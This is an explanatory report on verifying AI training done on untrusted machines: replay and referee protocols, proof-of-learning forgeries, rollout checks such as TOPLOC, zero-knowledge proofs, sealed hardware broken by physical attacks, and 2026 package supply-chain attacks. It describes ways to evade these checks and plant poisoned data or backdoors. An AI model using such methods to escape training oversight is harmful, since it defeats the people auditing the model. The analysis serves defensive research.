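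Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed another method in 2024. Each machine computes in 64 bits and rounds the result to 32, which usually removes the differences between machines. When a number lies close to a rounding boundary, the node records which way it rounded, and the checker rounds the same way. Arun and colleagues cite an overhead of 20 to 40 per cent for this method on GPT-2, which is less than RepOps adds for a similar model, but also 18 megabytes of rounding records per step. They object that nothing guarantees that the differences stay within the extra digits.

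### Two machines and a referee

If two nodes do the same job with reproducible software and return different results, at least one of them is wrong. A trusted computer could find out which by doing the whole job a third time, but a client with such a computer wouldn't need the nodes. The Verde protocol lets a much less powerful computer act as the referee. It adapts a method for ordinary programs that Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum published in 2013.

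Both nodes started from the same checkpoint and ended with different ones, so their results must have first differed at some step. The referee could find that step by comparing hashes from every step, but hashing that often takes too long. Hashing an eight-billion-parameter model and its optimiser averages took about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip, while a whole training step can take nine seconds on eight data-centre GPUs. The nodes therefore hash only a few checkpoints during training and add more closely spaced ones if there is a dispute.

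Suppose the run has 160,000 steps and each level has 20 checkpoints:

1. During training, each node saves a checkpoint every 8,000 steps. After the dispute begins, each sends the referee its 20 hashes. The first 11 match and the twelfth doesn't.
2. Both nodes return to checkpoint 11, rerun the next 8,000 steps and send a hash for every 400.
3. They rerun the first 400 steps that ended in different hashes and send a hash for every 20.
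4. They rerun the first disputed 20 steps and send a hash for each. The referee now knows the step.

Each node has rerun 8,000 + 400 + 20 = 8,420 steps, or 5.3 per cent of the original work. With N checkpoints per level, the share is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With 100 checkpoints per level, the figure falls to 1 per cent, but the nodes need more storage. At 32 bits, the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model take up 32 gigabytes, so 20 checkpoints take up 640 gigabytes. Each checkpoint must also include the optimiser averages, which a node needs to resume training, and these raise the total to 1.9 terabytes. A hundred checkpoints would take up 9.6 terabytes.

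Running the whole disputed step would still require the referee to have a machine that can hold the whole model, so Verde narrows the dispute to one operator, such as a single matrix multiplication. For every operator in the step, each node records the operation, where its inputs came from, where its outputs went, and a hash of each input and output. The node then hashes the records in pairs, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Its final hash is the one the node already sent for the checkpoint, so a cheating node can't change its account of the step once the referee asks for details.

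The referee looks for the first record on which the two nodes differ. What it does next depends on the difference:

- If the records describe different operations or connections, the referee compares them with the model that the client specified.
- If an input differs, the referee checks where it came from. The source is either the starting checkpoint or an earlier operator, and both nodes have already agreed on those.
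- If only the output differs, the referee gets the inputs from the nodes and runs that one operator.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee can divide the largest multiplications into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

If at least one node is honest, the referee is guaranteed to accept its result. This is better than a vote, in which two cheating nodes out of three would outvote the honest one. But if every node cheats, the referee accepts a wrong result, and if they all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve.

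Collusion is therefore the main danger in an open network. If the forty-node group paired its members at random in every round, each of the four dishonest nodes would be matched with an accomplice 7.7 per cent of the time. It could cheat in those rounds and behave honestly in the others. Keeping the pairs secret would hardly help, since two accomplices can see that they received the same data.

Duplicating every job at least doubles the work, and reproducible arithmetic adds more. For the one-billion-parameter Llama on an A100, the total is 2 × 1.67, or 3.3 times the work of ordinary 32-bit training. A group could instead duplicate a random 5 per cent of the jobs and use the referee only when the results differ. This adds about 5 per cent more work before the reproducibility overhead, but it replaces the guarantee with the probability in the first table.

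*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses two rivals, one of them honest, to help a judge decide which of two models is better, a question that a dispute over arithmetic can't settle. In the simplest version, each rival reports what it claims are the correct answers and the two models' answers to a sample of test questions. If the reports conflict, the judge checks one disputed answer and from then on believes the rival that was right about it. This would suit cases where checking an answer requires a laboratory experiment. The result is so far theoretical, and the more precise versions can require exponential work from the rivals.

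### Proofs from the training record

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning to try to avoid a complete second run. The trainer saves checkpoints during training as evidence, and a verifier reruns the segments in which the parameters changed most. They reasoned that genuine training makes small changes, so a forged record should contain suspicious jumps.

A forger who knows this rule knows which segments to get right. The forger can include a few large, genuine updates for the verifier to find and link them with small false ones. Because different GPUs give different results, the verifier also has to tolerate small errors, and a forger can stay within that tolerance. In a 2023 paper whose title calls proof-of-learning "more broken than you think", Congyu Fang and colleagues presented forgeries that took far less computation than earlier ones and worked with many settings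 of the verification.

Proof-of-training-data, from Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023), uses memorisation. For a short time after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well. A verifier with the checkpoints can therefore test whether the model saw the declared data in the declared order. But a model can memorise all the declared passages and still have trained on undeclared ones, so the test can miss poisoned data that was left out of the declaration.

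### A checker on the trainer's own machine

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a paper from September, move the replay to the machine that does the training. They did the work at Microsoft Research, mainly to let researchers prove which data a model had trained on. A checking program runs alongside the training and does the following at every step:

1. It records a short summary of the parameters, called a sketch, together with hashes of the optimiser's state and the batch.
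2. When the step is finished, it records the new sketch and the hash of the new optimiser state.
3. It combines a secret with everything recorded so far to draw a random number, which selects the step for checking with a probability of 1 per cent.
4. If it has selected the step, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared step again and compares the sketch and the optimiser's state. It also compares one parameter, chosen at random.
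5. It signs the record, which contains a hash of the previous record, and replaces its signing key.

An outsider then needs to check only the signatures, the hashes and the recorded results of the replays. Each replay uses the same GPU and software as the original step, so differences between machines don't arise.

A sketch is much faster to make than a hash of all the parameters. The program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q with far fewer columns, and hashes the product θQ. Suppose a row of θ has 4,096 parameters and Q has 41 columns. A change to the row can leave the product the same only if it alters at least 42 of the parameters. An attacker therefore can't hide a change to just a few of a row's parameters, and a broader change is more likely to include the parameter that the program picks at random to check.

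The proof offers little protection against an attacker who edits the parameters directly and designs the edit to avoid changing the sketch. In a model with two billion parameters, a random check would hit one of 42 altered values about once in 48 million tries, and the program makes this check in only 1 per cent of steps. The experimental evidence is stronger. Liu and Sharma searched for edits that would change the behaviour of a model with 100 million parameters without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every edit that had a meaningful effect.

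They also swapped, added and removed training sequences, spreading the changes evenly through the run. With 1 per cent of steps checked, the program almost always detected changes numerous enough for effective poisoning, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. But an attacker could concentrate the changes in a few steps. Alexandra Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. That many documents could fit in one large batch, which the program would have a 1 per cent chance of checking. Their result doesn't establish whether a single batch would be enough to plant the backdoor.

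The tests covered models with 100 million to two billion parameters, on one or two GPUs. Training the largest took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This is the favourable case, because GPUs that share a model spend part of their time waiting for each other, and the program can copy data while they wait. Even so, the overhead is far smaller than that of doing all the work twice.

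The trainer controls the machine, so the checking program has to keep its keys secret from the trainer. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code, and the saving depends on their assumption that the trainer can't imitate, extract or alter it without spoiling the record. They cite a 2003 technique for hiding keys in software, and other researchers recovered the key from that design in 2004. Newer disguises may be better, but an open network would give every attacker a copy to study for months.

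Liu and Sharma acknowledge that the program hasn't had a full security audit. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, to forge a record, and it hadn't succeeded after eight hours. This is only weak evidence that the program would resist a skilled attacker with more time. A stronger version would replace the disguised program with a cryptographic proof, but would need much more computation.

A trainer could also repeat the run until the program happens to check none of the false steps. To prevent this, the design allows only one registered attempt and counts an aborted run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that if 1 per cent of steps are checked, a cheat would need 100 complete runs on average. But the formula at the start of this section implies that a cheat who falsified 300 steps would need about 20 runs, and one who falsified a single step would usually succeed at the first attempt.

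### Checking generated text

In reinforcement learning, untrusted machines can do work that is easier to check. The current model generates answers, called rollouts, to set problems. Software scores them, and the trainer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generation can take most of the computing power, and the machines that do it need to communicate only occasionally.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model this way. Anyone could contribute a machine to generate rollouts, but the company's own trusted machines computed all the updates. A stranger could still influence the model by submitting false rollouts.

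Checking a rollout is much faster than generating it. A model generates text one token at a time, and the GPU must read the model's weights from memory again for each token. A checker that has the complete text can put all the tokens through the model in one pass. Jaghouar and colleagues say their method, TOPLOC, can check a rollout up to 100 times faster than a contributor can generate it.

TOPLOC tests whether the contributor ran the right model on the right text. After every 32 tokens, the contributor's software keeps the 128 last-layer activations with the largest magnitude. Large values reproduce more reliably across machines. When Ong and colleagues recomputed activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the exponent (the power of two that sets a number's size) matched for 99.2 per cent of the 64 largest values, against 91.5 per cent of all 4,096.

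The software then uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders to find a polynomial with 128 coefficients that passes through the 128 positions and values. Each coefficient takes up two bytes and the divisor takes up two more, so the proof is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth the size of the full activations. The checker recomputes the activations, evaluates the polynomial to get the contributor's values, and compares them with its own. For bf16, it rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ by too much on average.

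Ong and colleagues, most of whom work at Prime Intellect, report no errors in their tests. Results from honest machines with different GPUs, numbers of GPUs and attention software differed in at most 28 exponents. At least 67 differed when the generating machine had secretly added an instruction to praise tacos in every answer, and at least 125 differed when it had used a different model. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results from honest machines, so the gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence than the lack of false alarms in that test.

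Running the model with 8-bit numbers to save memory and time is one of the most tempting ways to cheat, and the margin for detecting it is small. Ong and colleagues think it may be possible to detect this reliably only when the node and the checker use the same hardware and attention software. Slight fine-tuning of the model is also hard to detect, and they didn't test compression of the stored attention data. A dishonest node could also generate the text with a small model, then run the large model over it once to produce valid proofs.

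### The checks around INTELLECT-2

Jaghouar and colleagues added a test to detect text from a smaller model, using the probability that the large model gave each token. When the large model generated the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1. Text from a smaller model also produces a second cluster of probabilities near 0.

Contributors could also save work by ending a rollout early. A rollout must therefore either reach the maximum length or finish with the token that marks the end of a text, and in the second case the model must have given that token a probability above 10 per cent. A contributor can still stop at the first point where that probability passes 10 per cent.

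To prevent contributors from picking easy problems, the system calculates a seed from the node's address, the training step and the number of rollouts the node has already submitted. The seed determines which problems the node gets, so a validator can repeat the selection. Producing the proofs slowed generation by about 1 per cent. Prime Intellect's validators did the checking, so they are part of the trusted base.

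The tests leave some room for manipulation. Contributors' machines ran the code that the model wrote for programming problems, and the only check Jaghouar and colleagues list for reported scores is that they fall within a permitted range. Unless the trainer recomputes the scores, a contributor could mark wrong answers as right. A contributor with spare computing power could also generate ten genuine answers and submit the one that best suited their purpose. TOPLOC would accept it because it came from the right model.

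### Checking without a trusted validator

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trusted validator with other nodes in the network. Several of the researchers work at Gradient, which develops decentralised AI systems. For each request, a public random draw selects one node to generate the text and several to verify it. The verifiers run the complete text through the model in one pass, as in TOPLOC, and vote on whether their activations are close enough to the first node's.

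Since most nodes are honest most of the time, a verifier could save effort by always voting yes. To prevent this, VeriLLM makes each verifier commit to its own activations with a Merkle tree before another random draw selects the values it must reveal. A verifier that did no computation can't supply those values and loses its deposit. Generation and verification requests also look the same to a node, which makes it harder to cheat on only one of them.

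Wang and colleagues tested the tolerance by running a seven-billion-parameter model on a gaming GPU and an Apple computer. Only one of 3,584 activations had a different exponent, compared with about 600 when the GPU ran a compressed version of the model. That difference clearly distinguishes the compressed model, but the test covered only one model on one pair of machines, so the same thresholds might not work elsewhere.

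The paper claims that verification takes about 1 per cent as much computation as generation. It calculates this share by dividing the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer. In the paper's own test, with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, that would be 80 per cent, so the formula can't be the source of the figure. The measurements don't support it either. The text gives an overhead of 0.78 per cent, but the timings show 1,278 milliseconds for generation and 33 for a verifier's pass, which is 2.6 per cent. Recording the result on a blockchain took another 15 milliseconds. These timings also measure delay rather than computation. If three verifiers each took 33 milliseconds at the same time, the extra computation would be nearly 8 per cent, which is still small but well above 1 per cent.

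VeriLLM's security depends on an honest majority in the whole network, not in every small group of verifiers. A node whose work is rejected can appeal to a larger group. This protects honest nodes from dishonest verifiers, but a cheating node whose accomplices approved its work has no reason to appeal. If one of the four dishonest nodes in the forty-node group generated the text, and three verifiers were drawn at random from the other 39 nodes, at least two of the three would be accomplices 1.2 per cent of the time. An honest verifier whom they outvoted could overturn the result only with a zero-knowledge proof that the computation was wrong.

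## Proving the work with cryptography or sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a short file showing that a computation is correct and revealing nothing else about it. Anyone can check the file without seeing the weights or the training data. Another approach is sealed hardware, in which a processor isolates a program from the machine's owner and signs a statement of what it is running. Proofs are still far too slow for a whole training run. Sealed hardware is fast, but in 2025 researchers broke several versions of it with cheap equipment.

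### From a training step to equations

The node that did the work is the prover, and whoever checks the proof is the verifier. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover first writes the computation as a set of equations in whole-number arithmetic, keeping only remainders after division by a large prime. It then fills in every intermediate value, including the activations and gradients, and commits to these values with a short fingerprint. The proof shows that the committed values satisfy all the equations.

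*zkLLMPoT* (2026) lists the properties such a proof needs. Soundness means a prover has practically no chance of getting a false claim accepted. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing beyond the claim. Succinctness means the proof's size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation.

Most of a training step, forward and backward, consists of matrix multiplications, and each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck proves such sums. Suppose the prover claims that four committed numbers, 3, 1, 4 and 2, add up to 10. They are the values of

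f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y

where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the two values of y together and sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, and calculates g(5) = 14. The prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 14.
3. The prover sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 8 − 2y. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 14, picks a random y, say 3, and calculates h(3) = 2.
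4. The prover uses its commitment to prove the value of f(5, 3), and the verifier checks that it is 2.

If the prover had claimed a total of 11, it would have needed a false g, such as 4 + 3x. At x = 5 this gives 19 instead of 14, so the prover must justify another false total, and in the end a false value of f, which the commitment exposes. The prover avoids detection only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the true and false lines cross. With a large prime there are so many points that this almost never happens.

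Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. The verifier does a few small calculations per round, while the prover works through all the remaining data. Provers usually replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of their own messages, which turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

### Functions and rounding that don't fit the equations

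Additions and multiplications translate directly into equations, but other operations don't. *zkDL* (2023), which claimed the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, needed a special method even for ReLU, a function that only replaces negative numbers with zero. Exponentials and square roots are harder. The usual solution is a table of every valid input-output pair and a proof that the table contains each pair the computation used. The table has 65,536 rows for a 16-bit input and would have 4.3 billion for a 32-bit input.

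Rounding is another problem, because the equations are exact and a GPU rounds its results. Most systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers first, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU normally runs. To prove the GPU's own arithmetic, the prover has to split each number into its sign, exponent and digits and add equations for the rounding. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that one multiplication and addition then needs about 90 equations. Sumcheck also doesn't work on rounded arithmetic, because it relies on regrouping the terms of a sum without changing the total, and with rounding the total can change.

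The intermediate values also take up a lot of memory. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

### What a proof costs now

In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself. They cited a time of about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a 125-million-parameter network.

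Later provers handle much larger models, but for a restricted kind of training. VeriLoRA proves steps of low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small add-on. In tests by Xia and colleagues on an A100 GPU, with 2,048 tokens per step, each proof took 253 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and 327 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one. Wang also co-wrote VeriLoRA, so this isn't an independent test.

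Xia and colleagues' table lists a slowdown of about 11,100 times for the smaller model, which can't be right. That figure implies an ordinary step takes 23 milliseconds, but the forward pass alone takes about 90 milliseconds at the A100's rated speed. With the backward pass included, the slowdown is at most about 1,400 times. Elsewhere, they put it at about a thousand.

Checking the proof took another 40 seconds. A verifier with the model, the data and a similar GPU could probably repeat the step in under a second. For now, such a proof doesn't save the verifier time, so the main reason to use one is to keep the model and data secret.

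*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines the proofs of all the training steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, which also ties the run to a declared list of data sources and licences. Proving a LoRA step takes 17 to 31 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take between two and four days. Checking the final certificate takes less than 0.2 seconds. These times are shorter than VeriLoRA's, but Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as not reported, so the two systems can't be compared fairly.

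Proving less is another way to save time. Earlier protocols prove the entire training process, from the data and a random seed to the finished model, according to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025). *zkLLMPoT* instead proves that a checkpoint achieves a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor, so the computation needed doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the operations it covers took 131 seconds to prove. Proof of the score might satisfy a buyer, but it wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

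None of this is close to practical for the forty-node group. At a thousandfold slowdown, proving a single round of thirty steps would take about three days. Proving one step in a hundred would still multiply the work by eleven. Proving one in 10,000 would add only 10 per cent, but a node could falsify about 30,000 steps before its chance of being caught reached 95 per cent.

Proofs for generated text may arrive sooner. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that claims to prove 53 tokens per second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That would be fast enough to check some rollouts in reinforcement learning, but the claim comes from the company's blog and hasn't been peer reviewed.

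### A plan for the largest training runs

Peigné and colleagues want regulators to be able to check how a company trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. They avoid most of the cost by proving only samples:

1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its training specification, its dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, its GPUs hash six sets of values in every layer at every step. Devices on the network cables, which belong to the auditor, hash the traffic between machines.
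3. The auditor picks a step, some of the committed values in it and random positions to examine.
4. The company reruns the step on its own GPUs and proves that the values at those positions follow from the values it committed to.

This is replay with a proof instead of a trusted checker. The auditor never sees the weights, the data or even the model's architecture. Hiding the architecture is unusual. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training normally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

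The paper measured only the preparation for a proof of training. On eight H100s training a seven-billion-parameter Llama, forcing the GPUs to produce the same bits on every run reduced speed by 1.6 per cent with 2,048-token texts and 8.2 per cent with 8,192-token texts. This slowdown is far smaller than that of RepOps, but the method only has to make results match on one type of GPU. A prototype for the hashing added a slowdown of 1.6 to 3.3 per cent.

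All the figures for larger models are estimates. For a 405-billion-parameter model, Peigné and colleagues expect training to cost 2 to 10 per cent more. Proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours and cost about $14,000. A mixture of small and large checks over 100,000 steps would cost $326,000, or 0.3 per cent of a $100 million run. They think a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. For the proving times, they assume that each GPU can handle a million equations per second, which they concede may be optimistic.

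The budget also seems to omit most of the hash checks. One output of a layer 16,384 values wide depends on 16,384 inputs and as many weights. The paper requires checking each of these values against its published hash, which takes about 1,500 equations per value, but it budgets for only six checks per output. If each value were checked separately, the hashing would take about 33 times as much work as the multiplications. Hashing whole rows together would avoid most of that work.

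Sampling can miss small changes here, as it can in ordinary replay. Examining 4,605 positions in a matrix is almost certain to catch a change to 1 per cent of its values. If someone alters only 100 of 33.6 million values, the chance of catching the change is 1.4 per cent, even when the auditor picks that matrix at that step.

The plan depends on conditions that suit a company under inspection. The auditor has to be able to install devices on the cables, but forty strangers with home connections could route traffic around them. Each type of GPU also needs its own rounding rules, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several sites. Hardware errors can also be mistaken for tampering, since a single wrong bit looks the same, and Peigné and colleagues expect somewhere between a hundred and a thousand such errors in a run of this size.

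The most important missing piece is the backward pass. Peigné and colleagues write that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Their first target is a model with one million parameters, and they say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The words "is possible" in their paper's title are therefore too strong. Xia and colleagues cite the paper, perhaps from a later version, under a more accurate title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes rerunning samples on isolated computers as a tentative first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as the fallback "if and when they mature".

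### How sealed hardware works

Sealed hardware, or a trusted execution environment, needs no equations. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a current system that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia GPUs. A distant verifier comes to trust it in four stages:

1. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's owner and operating system never receive, and it detects tampering. The protection extends to the GPUs and the links between them.
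2. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurement, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer. This system needs one statement for the Intel processor and another for the Nvidia GPUs.

The forty-node group could compile its training program, publish the hash and accept updates only from machines that prove they are running that program. The program would create a signing key inside the sealed memory. A dishonest owner could still unplug the machine, but couldn't send a false update without breaking the hardware's security.

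The protection slows the work only modestly. Asad and Grunseid trained models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight B200 GPUs, and training was 10 to 13 per cent slower with the protection on. Almost all of this slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs. Generating text was 1 to 3 per cent slower on a well-configured system and 30 to 40 per cent slower with standard software, because of how the software sends commands to the GPU. With the protection on, each command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, so a test with 181 commands per step took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all 181 and sent them as one, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent.

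Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of protection. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and Copik of ETH Zurich found a similar penalty of 4 to 8 per cent for generating text on the older H100.

All the B200 measurements come from a single machine with eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently. This matters for a large cluster but much less for training over the internet, because the encrypted path into each GPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second, 160 times as much as a 500-megabit connection can deliver. The bigger obstacle for volunteers is that gaming cards lack the feature. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes current systems as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several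 terabytes.

### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection but did not test whether it works. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD servers. It requires physical access to the machine, administrator rights and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted secret keys from the protected memory, including keys that sign the hardware's statements about what it is running. Anyone with such a key can forge a statement that an approved program is running in sealed hardware, while running a different program without that protection. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines the protection of Nvidia's GPUs, which depends on the processor beside them.

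Two other attacks published that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, broke protections on servers with an older type of memory. Battering RAM needs brief physical access and a device that costs about $50. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks.

A cloud company can reasonably rely on locked doors and cameras to make up for that, but in a network of strangers' machines, every participant has the physical access and administrator rights needed for an attack. Someone with one stolen key could also sign statements for dozens of machines that don't exist, which would make the Sybil attack possible again until the manufacturer revoked the key. The FAR.AI account recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering, but a volunteer who wanted to cheat would be in charge of their own enclosure.

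The group could instead keep sealed hardware in one guarded place and use it only for checking. Xia and colleagues describe a 2026 system that records hashes during fine-tuning and later reruns randomly chosen parts of it in sealed hardware. Recording slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it also took up 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training samples.

| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Sealed hardware |
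|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The checker, or a referee and at least one honest node | The designers of the proof system and its software | The chip makers, and everyone with physical access |
| Added cost | A few per cent for small samples, plus reproducible arithmetic; at least double if every job runs twice | About a thousand times the original work, for LoRA | 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs |
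| Largest model shown in training | 8 billion parameters, light fine-tuning only | 13 billion parameters, LoRA only | About 43 billion parameters, on one machine |
| Secrecy | The checker usually sees the model and data | Hides the model and data, but usually not the procedure | Hides everything from the machine's owner, unless the owner breaks it |
| Typical failure | The sample misses a few false steps, or two nodes collude | The equations omit something that matters | A stolen key signs false statements |

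For now, replay is the only one of the three that suits the forty-node group, and it still needs a way to handle GPUs that round differently. If the same group rented its machines from a few reputable data centres, sealed hardware would be better.

### The right program on the right data

A valid proof or signed statement shows which program ran and can also show which data it used, but not whether the program or the data was any good. If the declared dataset contains poisoned documents, an honest node will train on them and prove that it did so correctly.

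A valid proof can also establish less than it seems to. Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 attack in which a company proves that it ran a model of the promised size and design, but has chosen the weights so that most of the computation has no effect on the output. The proof is valid, but the customer gets the output of a much smaller model. When they tested a revised version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's output, it accepted proofs even after they had changed the weights. The mathematics was sound, but the code never connected the weights to the claim being proved.

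Sealed hardware has a similar gap, because it measures only the software present at launch. If the approved program later downloads a library or a file of weights and runs it without checking its hash, the signed statement stays valid whatever the download contains.

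## Using software modules that are not trusted

The forty-node group wrote very little of the code that its nodes run. The training program loads PyTorch and dozens of other packages, which load still more. Most of them come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish software. A Python package has the same access as the program that loads it, so a package for formatting log messages can read the weights, the node's signing key and any password the program can reach.

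Shared software also weakens the defences against dishonest nodes. The group planned for four dishonest nodes, but all forty nodes run the same program. One malicious library could corrupt all forty updates, and the median tolerates at most 19 bad ones. A checker that replayed the work with the same library would get the same wrong answer and approve it.

### What a training system loads

| Module | What a malicious version could do | Main defences |
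|---|---|---|
| Libraries | Steal passwords and keys, alter updates | Pinned hashes, reproducible builds, isolation |
| GPU kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) | Return wrong results for chosen inputs | A second implementation, tests of the output |
| Data loader | Add poisoned text, leave passages out | Published hashes of the data, no network access |
| Reinforcement-learning environment (the tasks a model practises on) | Teach bad habits, attack the machine it runs on | Isolation, review of sample tasks |
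| Grader | Reward wrong answers | A second grader on a random sample |
| Downloaded weights | Run a command on loading, contain a backdoor | Formats that hold only numbers, tests of the model |
| Code that the model writes | Read the answers, delete files, attack other machines | Disposable virtual machines with no network access |
| The volunteer's client | Take over every volunteer's computer | Published source, signatures, isolation |

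### Three attacks on packages in 2026

LiteLLM is a package that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. A training team might use it to have an outside model grade answers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. That compromise exposed a token, a kind of password for programs, that let the attackers publish versions of LiteLLM.

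Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. PyPI compared this with the package's usual traffic and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took whichever version was newest.

A bug in the LiteLLM malware led to its discovery. The malware ran whenever Python started, and it then started Python again, so copies multiplied until they crashed an engineer's computer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the engineer hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM; a plugin for a code editor had brought it in. On clusters that use Kubernetes, a common system for assigning jobs to machines, the malware also tried to install a backdoor on every machine.

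In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data from this attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

Malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library that organises training runs, appeared on PyPI on 30 April and also stole credentials. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, says it flagged the first version five minutes after publication and the second after nine. On 12 May, Lightning AI's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), still listed the cause as under investigation. Similar code links this attack to the one on LiteLLM. A hacking group has claimed responsibility, but Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* notes that nobody has independently verified the claim.

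LiteLLM suffered a second attack on 21 October, although the company had tightened its release process after the first. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describes what happened:

1. In May, the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but never revoked the key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token with full control of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the site where the company keeps its source code. This led to the tokens of two more engineers.
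3. The attacker changed the release system so that it fetched its source code from a different repository. The real one is called BerriAI/litellm and the false one was called Berri-AI/litellm.
4. A release normally needed approval from an account locked to one device in the office. That week the company had let any two engineers start and approve a release, so the attacker used two stolen tokens.
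5. LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published the malicious version.

The company noticed after about 80 minutes, and the package was on PyPI for 104 minutes. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within hours, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen logins.

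The thieves seem to have wanted credentials, not control over a model, but code that can read every password on a training machine can usually change the model's weights too. Stolen credentials also lead to further attacks, because some belong to people who publish other packages.

### Exact versions and a waiting period

The first defence is an inventory of every module, including those that other modules install. The group records in a lock file each module's name, version, source and file hash, and the installer rejects any file with a different hash. The lock file needs hashes as well as names and versions because, according to PyPI, only a hash identifies the actual file.

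Package names can also mislead. PyTorch Lightning is available as both "lightning" and "pytorch-lightning". OSV lists "pytorch-lightning" as the compromised package, but the security company Snyk says that "lightning" was malicious and "pytorch-lightning" was unaffected. Someone who searched for only one name could have missed the infection, whereas checking the installed package's hash would have shown whether it was the malicious one.

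A lock file from the day before would have kept all forty nodes from installing any of these malicious releases. The group still has to update sometimes, and it may choose a bad version when it does. PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, such as refusing any release less than three days old. Security fixes need an exception, or the group will run software with known flaws while it waits.

A three-day cooldown would have blocked both LiteLLM attacks, but it works only if someone finds the malware during the wait. In March, an engineer found it after their computer crashed. If nearly everyone waits three days, only automatic scanners and a few early users can detect malware in that time.

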